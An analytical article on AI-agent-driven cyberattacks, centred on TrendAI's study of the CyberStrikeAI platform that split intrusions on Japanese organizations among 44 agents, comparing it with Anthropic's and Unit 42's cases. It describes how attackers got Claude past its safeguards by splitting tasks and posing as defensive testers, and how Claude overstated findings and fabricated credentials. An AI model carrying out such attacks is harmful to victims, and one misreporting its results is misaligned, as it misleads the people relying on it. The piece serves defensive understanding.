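# How CyberStrikeAI divided attacks on Japanese organizations among 44 AI agents

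## What Trend Micro disclosed and what its evidence can show

On October 23, 2026, TrendAI, the enterprise security business of Japan's Trend Micro, published a study of three attacks on organizations in Japan. In one of them, the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source security testing tool, to divide the work of an intrusion among 44 AI agents. Their roles ranged from gathering information about a target to stealing data and writing reports. During a short period in October, the attacker probed at least 19 organizations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan.

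TrendAI researchers Bakuei Matsukawa and Joseph C Chen wrote the study. The Japanese edition, Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), has the same main title as the English one, "Not Only ARTEX". ARTEX is a different AI tool that other investigators had already found on servers aimed at Japanese and South Korean organizations. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) quotes the English edition at some length.

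The study came out in autumn, when Japanese companies and associations were announcing one data leak after another from their web systems and many people blamed AI. TrendAI counted 607 security incidents that Japanese organizations made public between January and September 2026, already more than the 594 in all of 2025, but the count does not show how many of the attackers used AI. Matsukawa and Chen sorted real examples of AI in attacks on Japan by how much the attackers used it. In an AI-driven attack, such as the CyberStrikeAI operation, AI runs the whole workflow. In an AI-assisted attack, people lead and AI helps them plan and build tools. In the third case, the attacker made only limited use of AI, for help with writing tools.

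### Agents, operators and the stages of an intrusion

An AI agent is an AI model with a task, a set of tools and some freedom to choose its next steps. It can run a program, read the result and decide what to run next, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and stops. The operator is the person or group running an attack. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Permission is the main difference between penetration testing and a crime, since both can use the same software.

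The Hacker News lists the stages that the CyberStrikeAI operator had automated. They are roughly the stages of any intrusion:

- Reconnaissance is gathering information about a target before trying to enter it.
- Vulnerability discovery is the search for weaknesses in what the reconnaissance turned up.
- Validation is checking whether a suspected weakness is real.
- Exploitation is using the weakness to get in.
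- Command and control is the channel through which the attacker then directs the system.
- Persistence is keeping access after the first entry.
- Exfiltration is copying data out of the victim's system.

The process ended with an automated report on each target. Professional penetration testers also finish with a report, because a client has paid for it.

TrendAI claims that the platform checked weaknesses at 19 identifiable organizations during the validation stage. This is a weaker claim than saying someone stole from 19 organizations. It is easy to confuse the two claims in headlines about the case because the platform could also automate the later stages.

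### CyberStrikeAI and the person who wrote it

Most of what the public knows about the tool's origins comes from *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* by Team Cymru, a security company that monitors internet traffic for signs of attacks. CyberStrikeAI's developer, who goes by the alias Ed1s0nZ, describes it on the code-sharing site GitHub as an "AI-native security testing platform". The developer says it combines more than 100 security tools, an "orchestration engine" to coordinate them, and predefined security roles. It uses AI models to direct security programs that a human tester would otherwise run one by one.

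Ed1s0nZ published the first CyberStrikeAI code on November 8, 2025. Team Cymru saw few servers running the tool around then and took notice of it only after Amazon's threat intelligence staff wrote about an attacker using AI against Fortinet FortiGate network devices. Amazon had shared an internet address. Team Cymru looked it up in its own scan data and found the name CyberStrikeAI in a banner, the short text with which a service identifies itself to anyone who connects. Between January 20 and February 26, 2026, Team Cymru saw 21 addresses running the tool. It listed nine in China, six in Singapore, three in the United States, and one each in Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland.

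Team Cymru called this "a sharp increase in operational usage". Perhaps it was, but use of a tool less than four months old is almost bound to increase, and 21 addresses is a small number. The method also misses any copy that does not respond to a scan, and it counts an honest tester's copy the same as a criminal's. The traffic records that Team Cymru describes connect one of the 21 addresses to an attack, and Amazon had already identified that address. A server's country is a poor guide to where its user is, because people often rent servers abroad.

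The more contentious assessment in Team Cymru's article is that CyberStrikeAI's developer, Ed1s0nZ, "has some ties to the Chinese government". The company offers two main grounds. First, Ed1s0nZ submitted CyberStrikeAI on December 19, 2025, to the Starlink Project of Knownsec 404, which is part of the Chinese security company Knownsec. According to research by DomainTools and others, Knownsec does work for China's Ministry of State Security and its army. The Hacker News, reporting on Team Cymru's findings in March 2026, added that a leak of more than 12,000 internal Knownsec documents in late 2025 had exposed government clients, hacking tools and stolen foreign data. Second, on January 5, 2026, Ed1s0nZ added to their GitHub profile a second-level contribution prize from a 2024 reward program of the CNNVD, a national database of software vulnerabilities that the Ministry of State Security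 oversees. Ed1s0nZ later removed it from the profile.

This evidence shows contact with bodies close to Chinese intelligence, and "some ties" is a fair, if loose, description of that. It does not show that any part of the state ordered, paid for or used CyberStrikeAI. The prize was for a 2024 program, and the tool's first public code dates from November 2025, so the prize is at best evidence about the developer. The deleted mention is suggestive, but Team Cymru first calls the removal only "potentially" a cover-up, then in its closing outlook calls it "an active effort to obscure these state ties", with nothing in between to justify the stronger claim. A developer who had just drawn the attention of foreign security researchers might also delete such a line out of ordinary caution.

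Ed1s0nZ says that "everything shared here is purely for research and learning". Developers of security tools often write something like this, and outsiders have no good way to test it. The Hacker News found a piece of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) in the same account, along with a collection of prompts for getting ChatGPT to ignore its rules. These do little to support the claim, since security researchers publish such things for study but people with other purposes publish them too.

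Knowing who developed CyberStrikeAI doesn't establish who used it against Japanese organizations in October, eleven months after the code appeared. The tool is open source, so anyone can download and run it without asking its developer, Ed1s0nZ. This has happened in at least one publicly known case, since the suspected user in the FortiGate campaign was a Russian speaker and Ed1s0nZ is based in China. Nobody has publicly identified the operator of the October attacks, and Team Cymru's claims about Ed1s0nZ, even if entirely correct, don't show who it was.

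A heading in TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), a Japanese trade-press account of the study, refers to Chinese-language features common to all three attacks. These features are a possible clue to who carried out the attacks, but a limited one in the CyberStrikeAI case. A Chinese speaker wrote the tool, so some Chinese on a server running it would be unsurprising whoever was using it. According to The Hacker News, TrendAI has no evidence that the three attacks share an operator.

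### What the researchers had in front of them

TrendAI based its analysis on three attack server environments, Trend Micro's term for the whole set-up an attacker used to run a series of attacks. Trend Micro lists their contents as tools and scripts for reconnaissance and attack, target lists, results and records of the attacks, and command histories. The three environments varied widely in complexity, from one close to skilled manual work to a platform of AI agents with its own command and control.

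The Hacker News describes all three environments as exposed. Attackers sometimes leave their own systems open. CyberInsider reported on a Chinese-speaking crime group that Cisco Talos researchers discovered in early 2026. The researchers noticed a compromised machine communicating with a download server, and the group had mistakenly left that server's file directory open to the public. The directory contained the group's malware and scripts, along with a target list of roughly 170,000 web addresses.

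Finding such a server is lucky for a defender. A victim normally sees only strange entries in its own logs and has to guess what produced them. GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) describes an investigation from the same month that used both kinds of evidence. The Japanese security firm first inferred from the logs of breached companies that an AI was probably doing the attacking. It confirmed this only when it examined the attacker's infrastructure and found ARTEX there.

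The material is strong evidence about the attacker's side. If CyberStrikeAI and definitions for 44 agents are on the server, there is little doubt about which tool the operator had or how that tool divided the work. The target lists and results show whom the operator went after. Each of the 19 organizations also had a report in the same format and an index of evidence, and TrendAI attributes these to "a structured process run by the platform". That seems right, because a person keeping notes by hand over a few hectic days would be unlikely to keep them so uniform.

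TrendAI reports "at least" 19 "identifiable" targets, so the number is a minimum for what this one environment contained. Some targets may have been impossible to name, and an operator can delete files or keep others on a second server that nobody has found.

The evidence about what happened to the victims is much weaker. A server of this kind holds the attacker's record of events, which can be wrong, especially when an AI model wrote it. A model may record a failed attack as a success or classify a harmless response as a serious flaw. To establish what happened inside an organization, an investigator needs that organization's own logs or its cooperation. An entry for a company in the platform's results is good evidence that the platform tried something there, but only a lead as to whether the attempt worked and, if it did, what the attacker took.

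The evidence is also weak on who the operator was. An attacker can rent a server under a false name. Analysts often try to recognize a group by its habits, such as the tools it prefers and the order in which it does things, but a large share of the habits here came from CyberStrikeAI, a public tool, and anyone else who downloads it can have the same ones.

The Hacker News reports that TrendAI does not know which AI models the attackers used. This limits what the case can tell us about AI, because the 44 agents could have run on a leading commercial model, whose maker might have noticed the abuse and cut it off, or on a model with downloadable weights, where no company would be in a position to notice. The attack server need not hold a copy of the model, since its software can send requests to a model running elsewhere.

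TrendAI had better evidence in another case. For *侵害までわずか6分* ("just six minutes to a breach"), it obtained more than 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking attacker who worked with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI assistant, between March 19 and April 21, 2026. The logs record what the attacker asked for and what the AI did in response. TrendAI used them to identify the AI product, put the attacker's share of the work at 11 percent, and count 59 occasions on which the AI proposed improvements that nobody had asked for. The public accounts of the CyberStrikeAI operation contain no comparable figure for the human share. They describe a platform and its output, so the operator's part in producing that output must be inferred.

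These three environments may not be typical. Researchers found them because they were exposed, and such studies miss operators who secure their servers properly. Three cases are enough to show that AI's part in attacks on Japan varies widely, but not what share of the attacks involve AI, let alone what share resemble the CyberStrikeAI case.

### One company's account

Everything specific about the October operation comes from TrendAI, which sells security to businesses and describes itself as a global leader in AI security. It therefore has a commercial interest in customers worrying about AI attacks. Its public statements can be dramatic. In a July roundup of state-backed hacking, TrendAI (2026) quoted its director of cybercrime research, Robert McArdle, as saying that AI had become "a teammate embedded in the operation itself".

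The October study is more restrained than that. According to its introduction, attackers still get in as they always have, through outdated systems on the public internet and faulty settings. It also classifies two of its three cases as less than AI-driven. A company trying to exaggerate would probably have written it differently. The commercial interest is a reason to want a second source, but only a weak reason to think the account is false.

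TrendAI appears to be the only source of information about this server as of early December 2026. The articles in The Hacker News and TECH+ repeat its study, so their agreement on the figures of 44, 19 and 16 adds no evidence for them.

Other investigators have confirmed that attacks of this general type are happening. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published a week after the TrendAI study, describes recent intrusions in which attackers used agent frameworks to automate much of the work. GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ found six more servers that were using AI mainly against Japanese companies. In mid-November, The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reported about 1,000 suspect servers since October, of which JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination center for computer security incidents, was tracking 600 to 700.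 TrendAI's account is more believable because several others were seeing similar activity in the same weeks, but their findings don't verify any of its details.

*Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the largest number so far. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, counted about 4,200 exposed copies of AI hacking tools worldwide by the end of November. This count can't be compared directly with Team Cymru's 21 addresses from February, because Team Cymru counted one tool and Shadowserver counted a whole class of them. An exposed copy may also belong to a student or a hired tester. There has very likely been a steep rise, but these two figures can't show how steep it was or how much of it is CyberStrikeAI.

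## How the work was divided among the 44 agents

Dividing labor among AI agents means giving them different tasks, with one agent's results becoming another's starting point. In a software project, for example, one agent might write the code and another might test it. It is also common for a single agent to do every task in turn, or for an operator to start many copies of one agent and give each the whole job on a different target.

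The choice affects how long the job takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a penetration testing firm has 20 clients and each test has eight ten-minute stages. One agent would need 80 minutes per client, or nearly 27 hours in total. With eight specialized agents, one per stage, the first test still takes 80 minutes, but the first agent can start on the next client after ten. After the first test, another finishes every ten minutes, so all 20 take four and a half hours. Twenty agents working at the same time, each handling one client's whole test, would need only 80 minutes.

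So specialization isn't the fastest arrangement if the operator can run enough copies. But each specialist needs only the instructions and tools for its own task, and the operator can change one without changing the others. The operator can also combine the arrangements by running several copies of each specialist.

Public accounts of the CyberStrikeAI operation describe agents that specialized in different parts of the attack, rather than 44 identical agents that each attacked a different organization from start to finish. The Hacker News writes of "delegating the work among 44 agents to handle various aspects of the attack". TECH+ reports that the attacker had the agents split the work, and its summary adds that they worked in coordination.

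### The eight kinds of work

According to The Hacker News, CyberStrikeAI turned the attack into a "repeatable workflow" that the operator could run on the next target. The workflow included eight kinds of work. For most of them, press accounts give little detail beyond the fact that the platform automated them.

The automated workflow began with reconnaissance. Large organizations lose track of old campaign sites and test servers, so a patient outsider can end up with a better list of an organization's online systems than the organization itself has. The Hacker News does not report how organizations became targets.

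The search for weaknesses produces a list of suspected ones, such as software with a known flaw or a setting that the owner should have changed. The Hacker News does not name any product or type of flaw for the CyberStrikeAI operation, but it gives more detail about the other two attacks in the study, where AI had a smaller part. One operator targeted network devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha, and the other broke into a geographic data server that still had its default login details.

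Many suspected flaws turn out not to be real. For instance, a server may report an old version number even though its owner has already fixed the flaw. Defenders need validation as much as attackers do. In an August press release about AESIR, its system for finding and fixing flaws, TrendAI (2026) describes validation as a separate step after discovery that keeps real risks from being lost among false alarms. This step includes building a working demonstration of the flaw.

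It is unclear how far validation went in the CyberStrikeAI operation. Validation can mean anything from examining a server's responses more closely to triggering the flaw, which is hard to distinguish from exploitation. Validation is still one of the better documented stages, because TrendAI counted at least 19 organizations involved.

The Hacker News and TECH+ both list exploitation among the automated stages, but The Hacker News gives no example of a break-in by the platform.

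A simple scanner doesn't need a command and control channel, so including one suggests that the platform could do more than look for weak spots. TECH+ leaves command and control out of its list and goes straight from exploitation to keeping access, probably for brevity, since Trend Micro explicitly mentions it in describing the most automated of the three server environments. The press accounts don't make clear whether the agents only set up the channel for a person to use or also decided what to send through it, which would be a much bigger change from older attack tools.

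Persistence means keeping access in the days and weeks after the break-in, when a restart, a password change or an update can shut the intruder out. Here too, the accounts report that the platform automated the work but give no details.

The CyberStrikeAI platform had a stage for stealing data, but The Hacker News doesn't list anything taken in that operation. It does for the human-led attack in the same study, where the attacker took land and commercial records, Windows login details and email data. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that the 44 agents stole data.

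Reporting comes last. An operator with this many targets needs a way to see which are worth more time. Each of the 19 reports came with an index of evidence, presumably a list of the material behind the findings.

The evidence of actual use is much better for some stages than for others. Validation and reporting left results that TrendAI could count. Reconnaissance and the search for weaknesses must also have happened in some form, since nobody can check a suspected weakness without first finding a target and a reason for suspicion. The press accounts show that the workflow also covered exploitation, command and control, persistence and exfiltration, but not that an agent ever completed any of these stages.

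### Forms and fake login pages in Japanese

The platform could also generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese. A fake login page imitates a real one to trick people into typing in their passwords. The rest of the workflow, as far as the accounts describe it, targets machines rather than people. Neither The Hacker News nor TECH+ assigns the pages to one of the eight kinds of work.

TECH+ describes the pages as a feature of the platform, and The Hacker News writes only that the setup enabled them. Neither description shows that the operator put such a page online or that anyone entered a password on one.

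Foreign fraudsters used to struggle to write convincing Japanese, and their clumsy wording helped warn victims. Current AI models write fluent Japanese, so that obstacle has mostly gone. The pages therefore reveal very little about the operator, who could be a native speaker or someone who can't read Japanese at all.

The function fits a target list made up mostly of Japanese organizations. If the operator prepared the platform specifically for Japanese, that would suggest a plan to deceive Japanese users in particular. If the operator just had a model that could write a page in any language on request, as nearly every large AI model can, the function would be almost no evidence of such a plan.

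### The uniform reports as evidence

TrendAI, quoted by The Hacker News, attributes the uniform reports to a structured process "rather than ad hoc notes left by an operator". But a careful person could also have written uniform reports from a template, as professional penetration testers routinely do, and that is harder to rule out than ad hoc notes.

The same TrendAI study describes an experienced operator with "established practices for automation and evidence management" in the attack where AI only helped write tools. That person stayed organized without a platform of agents, so tidy records alone can't establish that AI agents were involved.

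An ordinary program could also have filled in the same form 19 times. The uniform format is good evidence of automation, but it would look much the same whether an AI model wrote the findings or a simple script pasted them in.

TrendAI's reading is the most likely one because the researchers found CyberStrikeAI in use on the server, with automated reporting as the last step of its workflow, along with reports of the kind that step would produce. An operator with this setup would be unlikely to write the reports by hand. The logs and command histories might settle the question by showing which program created each report and when, but The Hacker News doesn't quote any.

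The fact that each of the 19 organizations had a report may not show that the platform was thorough. The press accounts don't explain how TrendAI compiled its list, and if it identified the organizations from the reports, every organization listed would have one by definition. The platform might, for example, have tried 40 organizations and finished reports on only 19. The reports' matching format is therefore safer evidence than their complete coverage.

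A structured process can also include a person who starts each stage or approves the results before the next one begins. A consistent layout is not evidence that the findings are correct.

### What the number 44 counts

"44 agents" could mean at least three things: 44 different AI models, 44 copies running at the same time, or 44 defined roles, each with its own task.

The 44 agents were probably not 44 different models. In a September press release, TrendAI (2026) lists three components of an AI agent: the model that does the reasoning, the tools and data the agent can use, and a "harness", the software that coordinates the agent and any sub-agents under it. Many agents can therefore share one model. For example, an operator could make two agents from the same model by giving it one set of instructions and tools for reconnaissance and another for writing reports. In principle, all 44 could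 have run on a single model.

The figure of 44 very likely refers to agents rather than AI models, because TrendAI does not know which models the attackers used. When TrendAI counts models, it calls them models, as in its description of AESIR as using seven AI models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI.

The possibility that 44 counts running copies is harder to rule out. The researchers had logs that might have shown how many agents were active at a given moment. But that number normally rises and falls as tasks begin and end, so it would probably be reported as something like "up to 44 at a time". The Hacker News and TECH+ both give the figure as 44, without tying it to a particular time.

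The 44 agents are most likely 44 defined roles. This fits the description of agents handling different aspects of the attack, and the contents list of the Japanese edition, where Trend Micro labels the case an "agent-type harness" responsible for the whole process. TrendAI uses "harness" to mean a single piece of software with sub-agents under it, so 44 may well be the number of sub-agents listed in that software. CyberStrikeAI's developer also advertises predefined security roles, which supports the same reading. The evidence is not conclusive, because 44 could still be the total for a smaller number of roles with several copies each.

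If 44 refers to roles, some may never have been used, since a role can be configured without the operator ever running it. The press accounts also do not establish who defined the roles. If the operator wrote them, the number is evidence of considerable preparation, but if all 44 come with CyberStrikeAI, anyone who downloads the tool has the same set and the number only describes the software.

Nobody has published how many agents did each of the eight kinds of work, and this cannot be worked out from the total. Forty-four agents is an average of 5.5 for each kind, but the average would be the same if four kinds had five agents each and four had six, or if reconnaissance had 37 and the other seven kinds had one each. Some agents may also have worked at several stages or only coordinated the others, in which case dividing by eight makes no sense.

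The number of agents doesn't measure speed or skill either. If the penetration testing firm with eight specialists added a second specialist at one stage, its tests would not finish any sooner, because they would still have to queue at the other seven. And 44 agents running on a weak model may well do worse than one agent running on a strong model.

Agent counts are not a reliable way to compare how powerful attacks are. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on November 4, 2026, describes one operator who used a "12-agent AI attack mesh" against organizations in 11 countries. The CyberStrikeAI operation had almost four times as many agents, but that doesn't make it almost four times as powerful. One designer may split reconnaissance into five narrow roles where another gives it all to one broad agent, and the two systems could do the same work. Acronis and TrendAI may also define an agent differently.

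### What the public accounts leave out

The missing details are the ones that an outsider would need in order to judge how the platform really worked. The press accounts of TrendAI's study do not include:

- the names and exact tasks of the 44 agents, or whether the roles came with CyberStrikeAI
- the number of agents for each kind of work, or how many ran at once
- how the agents coordinated, including how results passed from one to the next and what happened when an agent failed or got something wrong
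- which AI models the agents used, and whether they all used the same one

TrendAI can't fill the last of these gaps, and Trend Micro's Japanese edition has a section on what is still unclear. The company probably knows more about the agents' roles than it has published, since it must have had something to count. There is a good reason to withhold that detail, because a full description of a working set of attack agents would help the next attacker. But without it, outsiders can't check whether 44 is a reasonable count or too high.

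The most important gap is how the work was coordinated. If a lead agent assigned tasks to the others and collected their results, that was a full division of labor. But a person could also have picked one of the 44 roles, read its output and then picked another. The agents would then be closer to a set of tools, even if each one used an AI model.

TrendAI classifies the case as AI-driven, with AI running the whole workflow. This suggests that a lead agent or some other automatic process assigned the work. The press accounts are less clear. TECH+ writes that the attacker had the agents share the work, while The Hacker News writes only that the activity involved delegating it. Either description could fit a person who assigned every task or one who started the platform and left the rest to the software.

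## How much ran without a person

People use "automated", "autonomous" and "unattended" almost interchangeably about attacks like this one. They are different claims, though, and each needs its own evidence.

Automation means that a fixed sequence of steps runs by itself. In a company's nightly backup, for example, a program copies the same folders to the same disk, and if a folder is missing, it follows whatever rule a programmer wrote for that case. Autonomy means that the system chooses its next step based on what it has just found. An AI agent running the backup might search for the missing folder, work out that someone had renamed it, and copy it under the new name, even though nobody had written a rule for that.

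Neither word implies that a person is present or absent. The backup normally runs in an empty building, but a technician could watch it. AI coding assistants often choose each command themselves and then wait for a programmer to approve it, so they can be autonomous and closely supervised at once. The degree of supervision also varies, since an operator can approve every step, approve only the risky ones, watch without intervening, or just read the results afterward.

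The 19 uniform reports point to automation. To show autonomy, an investigator would need records in which the next step depended on the last result in a way no script had fixed in advance. To show that nobody was watching, the investigator would need evidence such as many hours without human input, or mistakes that anyone watching would have corrected.

### TrendAI's three degrees of AI use

TrendAI categorizes attacks by how much of the work AI did. The CyberStrikeAI operation is the AI-driven case, and the other two attacks in the study help show what TrendAI means by "AI-driven".

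A person led the AI-assisted attack with help from a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The attack lasted 24 days in August and September 2026, according to The Hacker News, and took data from a map server that still used its default login details. AI is unlikely to have helped much with getting in, since such details are usually in the manual.

TrendAI's analysis indicates that the campaign was also partly aimed at AI workflow platforms and inference services, which run trained models for their users. The goal was to get a large amount of their computing capacity cheaply. It is unclear whether the attacker meant to use it in further attacks or sell it.

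In the case where AI only helped write tools, TrendAI estimates that one operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. According to The Hacker News, the operator chose targets opportunistically, attacking exposed VPN devices, which let employees connect to the company network from outside, and servers running WebLogic, Oracle's software for business applications. The operator got in through published flaws, the devices' own management functions, or passwords stored in configuration files. The lists of WebLogic servers included organizations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia.

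TrendAI's three categories describe how much an attack relied on AI, which is separate from how much human control it involved. The operator in this case was already experienced at automation and used a good deal of it with very little AI. A script that AI helped to write can run all weekend with nobody at the keyboard, but TrendAI would still classify the case as limited AI use. An operator who had AI agents carry out every stage but personally approved each stage would fit the AI-driven category.

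The categories also depend on the traces that AI use leaves. Trend Micro's heading for the case of limited use refers to traces of AI in the making of tools. An operator who used a separate laptop to ask a chatbot for advice would leave no such trace on the attack server, so AI may have played a larger part in that case, and in the human-led one, than the traces suggest.

### Who made each decision in the CyberStrikeAI operation

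A person almost certainly chose the region. Most of the identifiable organizations were in Japan, and The Hacker News reports that the operator also targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An agent told to find weak servers anywhere in the world would be unlikely to produce such a list. It is less clear whether a person or the software chose the individual organizations. The operator could have typed in 19 names, or could have asked the software for poorly maintained systems in Japan and accepted whatever it returned. Target lists on a server are consistent with both explanations.

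Somebody also had to obtain the server, install CyberStrikeAI, connect it to an AI model and start it. The public accounts do not describe anyone doing this, but it is a safe inference from how such software works. It is not clear from these accounts how often the person had to start it. A person who gave one instruction covering all 19 organizations would have left far more to the software than one who gave a separate instruction for each. The activity was concentrated in a short period of October, which is consistent with either possibility.

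The evidence suggests that software determined the next step, but it is less clear that the software was making a choice. The "repeatable workflow" that The Hacker News describes seems to have had a fixed order of stages, which is automation. Most likely, whoever configured the platform set that order, and the agents had some freedom within each stage. For example, an agent checking a suspected weakness might decide which test to run first, but not whether to check the weakness before exploiting it.

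Moving from checking a weakness to exploiting it matters most here, because it turns a probe into a break-in. A cautious operator would want to approve that step even if the agents did everything else. The public accounts do not show who or what made that decision in the CyberStrikeAI operation, or whether the decision ever arose.

Software very probably judged each result first, because the platform ran validation, which consists of such judgments. A person may have made a second judgment by reading the reports. The operator presumably wanted the results for something, but the reports' existence doesn't prove that a person read them, since reports can go unread and one agent can write a report for another.

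The public accounts list no stolen data from this operation, so there is no use of such data to attribute to a person or to the AI agents. The platform has an exfiltration stage, but that does not show who would have decided what to keep, sell or publish.

### The human share in Anthropic's espionage case

Investigators have described the operator's role in much more detail in other cases. The best known is the campaign reported in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

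The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and gave them to Claude sub-agents. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. People chose the targets. Without guidance, Claude then explored several targets' systems at once and looked for weaknesses. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorized the use of stolen credentials deeper in a network, and decided what data to take and keep.

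According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people did 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. These are shares of different totals. If people did 10 to 20 percent of the tactical work and all of the strategic work, such as choosing targets, their share of the total effort must be higher than their share of the tactical work. Both ranges can then be right only if the strategic work was at most about a ninth of the total effort. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a law firm's summary, omits this distinction and describes Claude as carrying out 80 to 90 percent of "the operation".

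It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Anthropic does not explain how it derived them from the pace and volume of requests and patterns of activity. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing to exploit it, breaking in and exploring the system, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. If the two-minute review went with the one-hour run and the ten-minute review with the four-hour run, the person accounts for 3 to 4 percent of the time. The person's share of the number of actions would probably be smaller. Yet the framework was waiting for that approval, so by another reasonable measure the person decided whether the break-in would happen.

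The figure of 10 to 20 percent may be too low, because Anthropic can see only what happens in Claude. If the operators spent a week discussing targets with their superiors, or worked by hand with other tools, Claude's records would not show it. TrendAI's figure of 11 percent for the attacker who used Gemini CLI has the same weakness, because it also came from logs of sessions with an AI model.

Anthropic argues that the pace of the campaign "proves the use of an autonomous model". At its peak, the activity involved thousands of requests, at several operations per second. A person couldn't have typed each request at that rate, so the pace is evidence of automation. It doesn't prove autonomy, because an ordinary scanner with no AI can work faster. Anthropic's better evidence for autonomy is that Claude tailored its attacks to the weaknesses it had found and worked out for itself which stolen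 credentials gave access to which services.

Claude also made mistakes that gave people a reason to stay involved. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. AI models have improved much since September 2025, so that campaign's error rate is a poor guide to October 2026. But an operator who had used agents before might well have kept checking their results.

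Critics' more basic complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. Its report contains no internet addresses, domain names, file fingerprints or log samples, which security companies usually publish so that others can look for the same attacker. The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so there may have been few distinctive files to share, but this would not explain the lack of addresses and domains. Anthropic also sells Claude, and can benefit commercially from a story in which Claude does the work of a team of hackers and Anthropic catches them. On the other hand, a company inventing a flattering story would probably have left out the fabricated credentials. The general picture is believable, but the percentages are best treated as rough estimates by the only party that has seen the data.

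### The ten-hour intrusion

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published in September 2026, describes a break-in at a company. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, responded to the attack. The attacker got in through a public interface to one of the company's services. AI agents then mapped the internal systems and searched the company's code for passwords and access tokens. These led to the system where the company kept its secrets, and from there to root access (full administrator rights). The agents also took over some of the company's own AI services. The main work of the intrusion took less than ten hours, while Unit 42 would have expected human teams to take about two weeks.

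Under its diagram of the attack, Unit 42 writes that the attacker "sets objectives and makes consequential decisions" while specialized agents carry out the work, share results and adapt. Its opening statement that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously" is consistent with this if the word refers to how the agents chose their steps, but read alone, it could easily suggest that nobody was in charge. 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェントを使ったサイバー攻撃、10時間未満にroot権限まで到達 Unit 42が実インシデントを分析*, warned Japanese readers that it is inaccurate to see the case as AI attacking a company on its own.

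Unit 42 gives no percentage for the human share and does not list the consequential decisions. The ten hours are little help in estimating that share, because one person could have sat at the screen the whole time.

The evidence that the attacker used AI at all is fairly good. Unit 42 found parallel calls to several AI models, structured text files that passed information between agents, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. The attacker also claimed to have used AI during negotiations after the break-in, but this is weaker evidence because someone making demands of a victim has good reason to exaggerate their abilities. Later coverage also made the claim broader. Unit 42 reported that the attacker claimed to have used frontier AI models and agent frameworks built for attacks. SC Media, drawing on reporting by The Register, later wrote in *Human attacker uses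 AI agents to breach enterprise network* that the attacker had told the negotiators that AI agents carried out every stage.

Unit 42 also corrected its account, which first described the case as a ransomware attack. 三村 notes that Unit 42 changed this to an intrusion on September 3.

At the end, the attacker had an agent leave an 80-page technical audit of the company's security, listing dozens of weaknesses that the attack had exploited. A person could also have told agents to write the 19 reports in the CyberStrikeAI operation.

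Unit 42 also counted more than 50 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what attackers do. The count indicates how varied the attack was, but not whether a person or an AI chose the techniques. An agent that searches a company's code for passwords gets the same label as a person who does it by hand. Anthropic has pointed out that the catalog has no entry for AI-directed execution without human intervention. All 13,873 observations of malicious activity in one Anthropic study fit the existing categories, even though those categories do not capture what set the most dangerous attackers apart.

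### What "automated the entire workflow" leaves open

TrendAI's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, describe AI-agent platforms that "automated the entire workflow, including command and control". This is the phrase that most strongly suggests an unattended attack.

The researchers describe a platform, which can have software for every stage of an attack even if no single attack has gone through all of them.

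Even if one attack did run from start to finish, a person could have approved steps along the way. Anthropic writes that the espionage group's framework "autonomously progressed" through its phases, from reconnaissance to the theft of data. In the same report, Anthropic describes people approving the exploitation and deciding what data to take. Both can be true, because an approval takes a few minutes and the software does everything before and after it. TrendAI could reasonably have called that campaign AI-driven too, under its own definition.

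Supervision can also leave little trace on a server. An operator who reads a report, finds nothing wrong and lets the agents continue has supervised the attack, but may leave only a record that someone opened a file. Finding few traces of a person is therefore weak evidence that no one was supervising.

There is good evidence that another attack ran without a person. Trend Micro's *兆候はすでにあった* discusses a ransomware case in which an AI agent planned and carried out every step, from the first break-in to the destruction of data. The agent never saved the encryption key it had generated, and it gave the victim a placeholder instead of a payment address, so the attack could not have earned any money even if the victim had been willing to pay. An attentive criminal would surely have noticed these mistakes, though one who was careless or only experimenting might not have. The public accounts of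 the CyberStrikeAI operation describe no similar mistakes.

Trend Micro called the ransomware case "autonomous". In October, it described the CyberStrikeAI case as "AI-driven" in a heading, while The Hacker News used the phrase "autonomous and AI-assisted attacks" in the short description of its article. "AI-driven" is the safer term for what the company has published, though a heading is weak evidence of what researchers believe, and TrendAI may not have meant anything by the difference.

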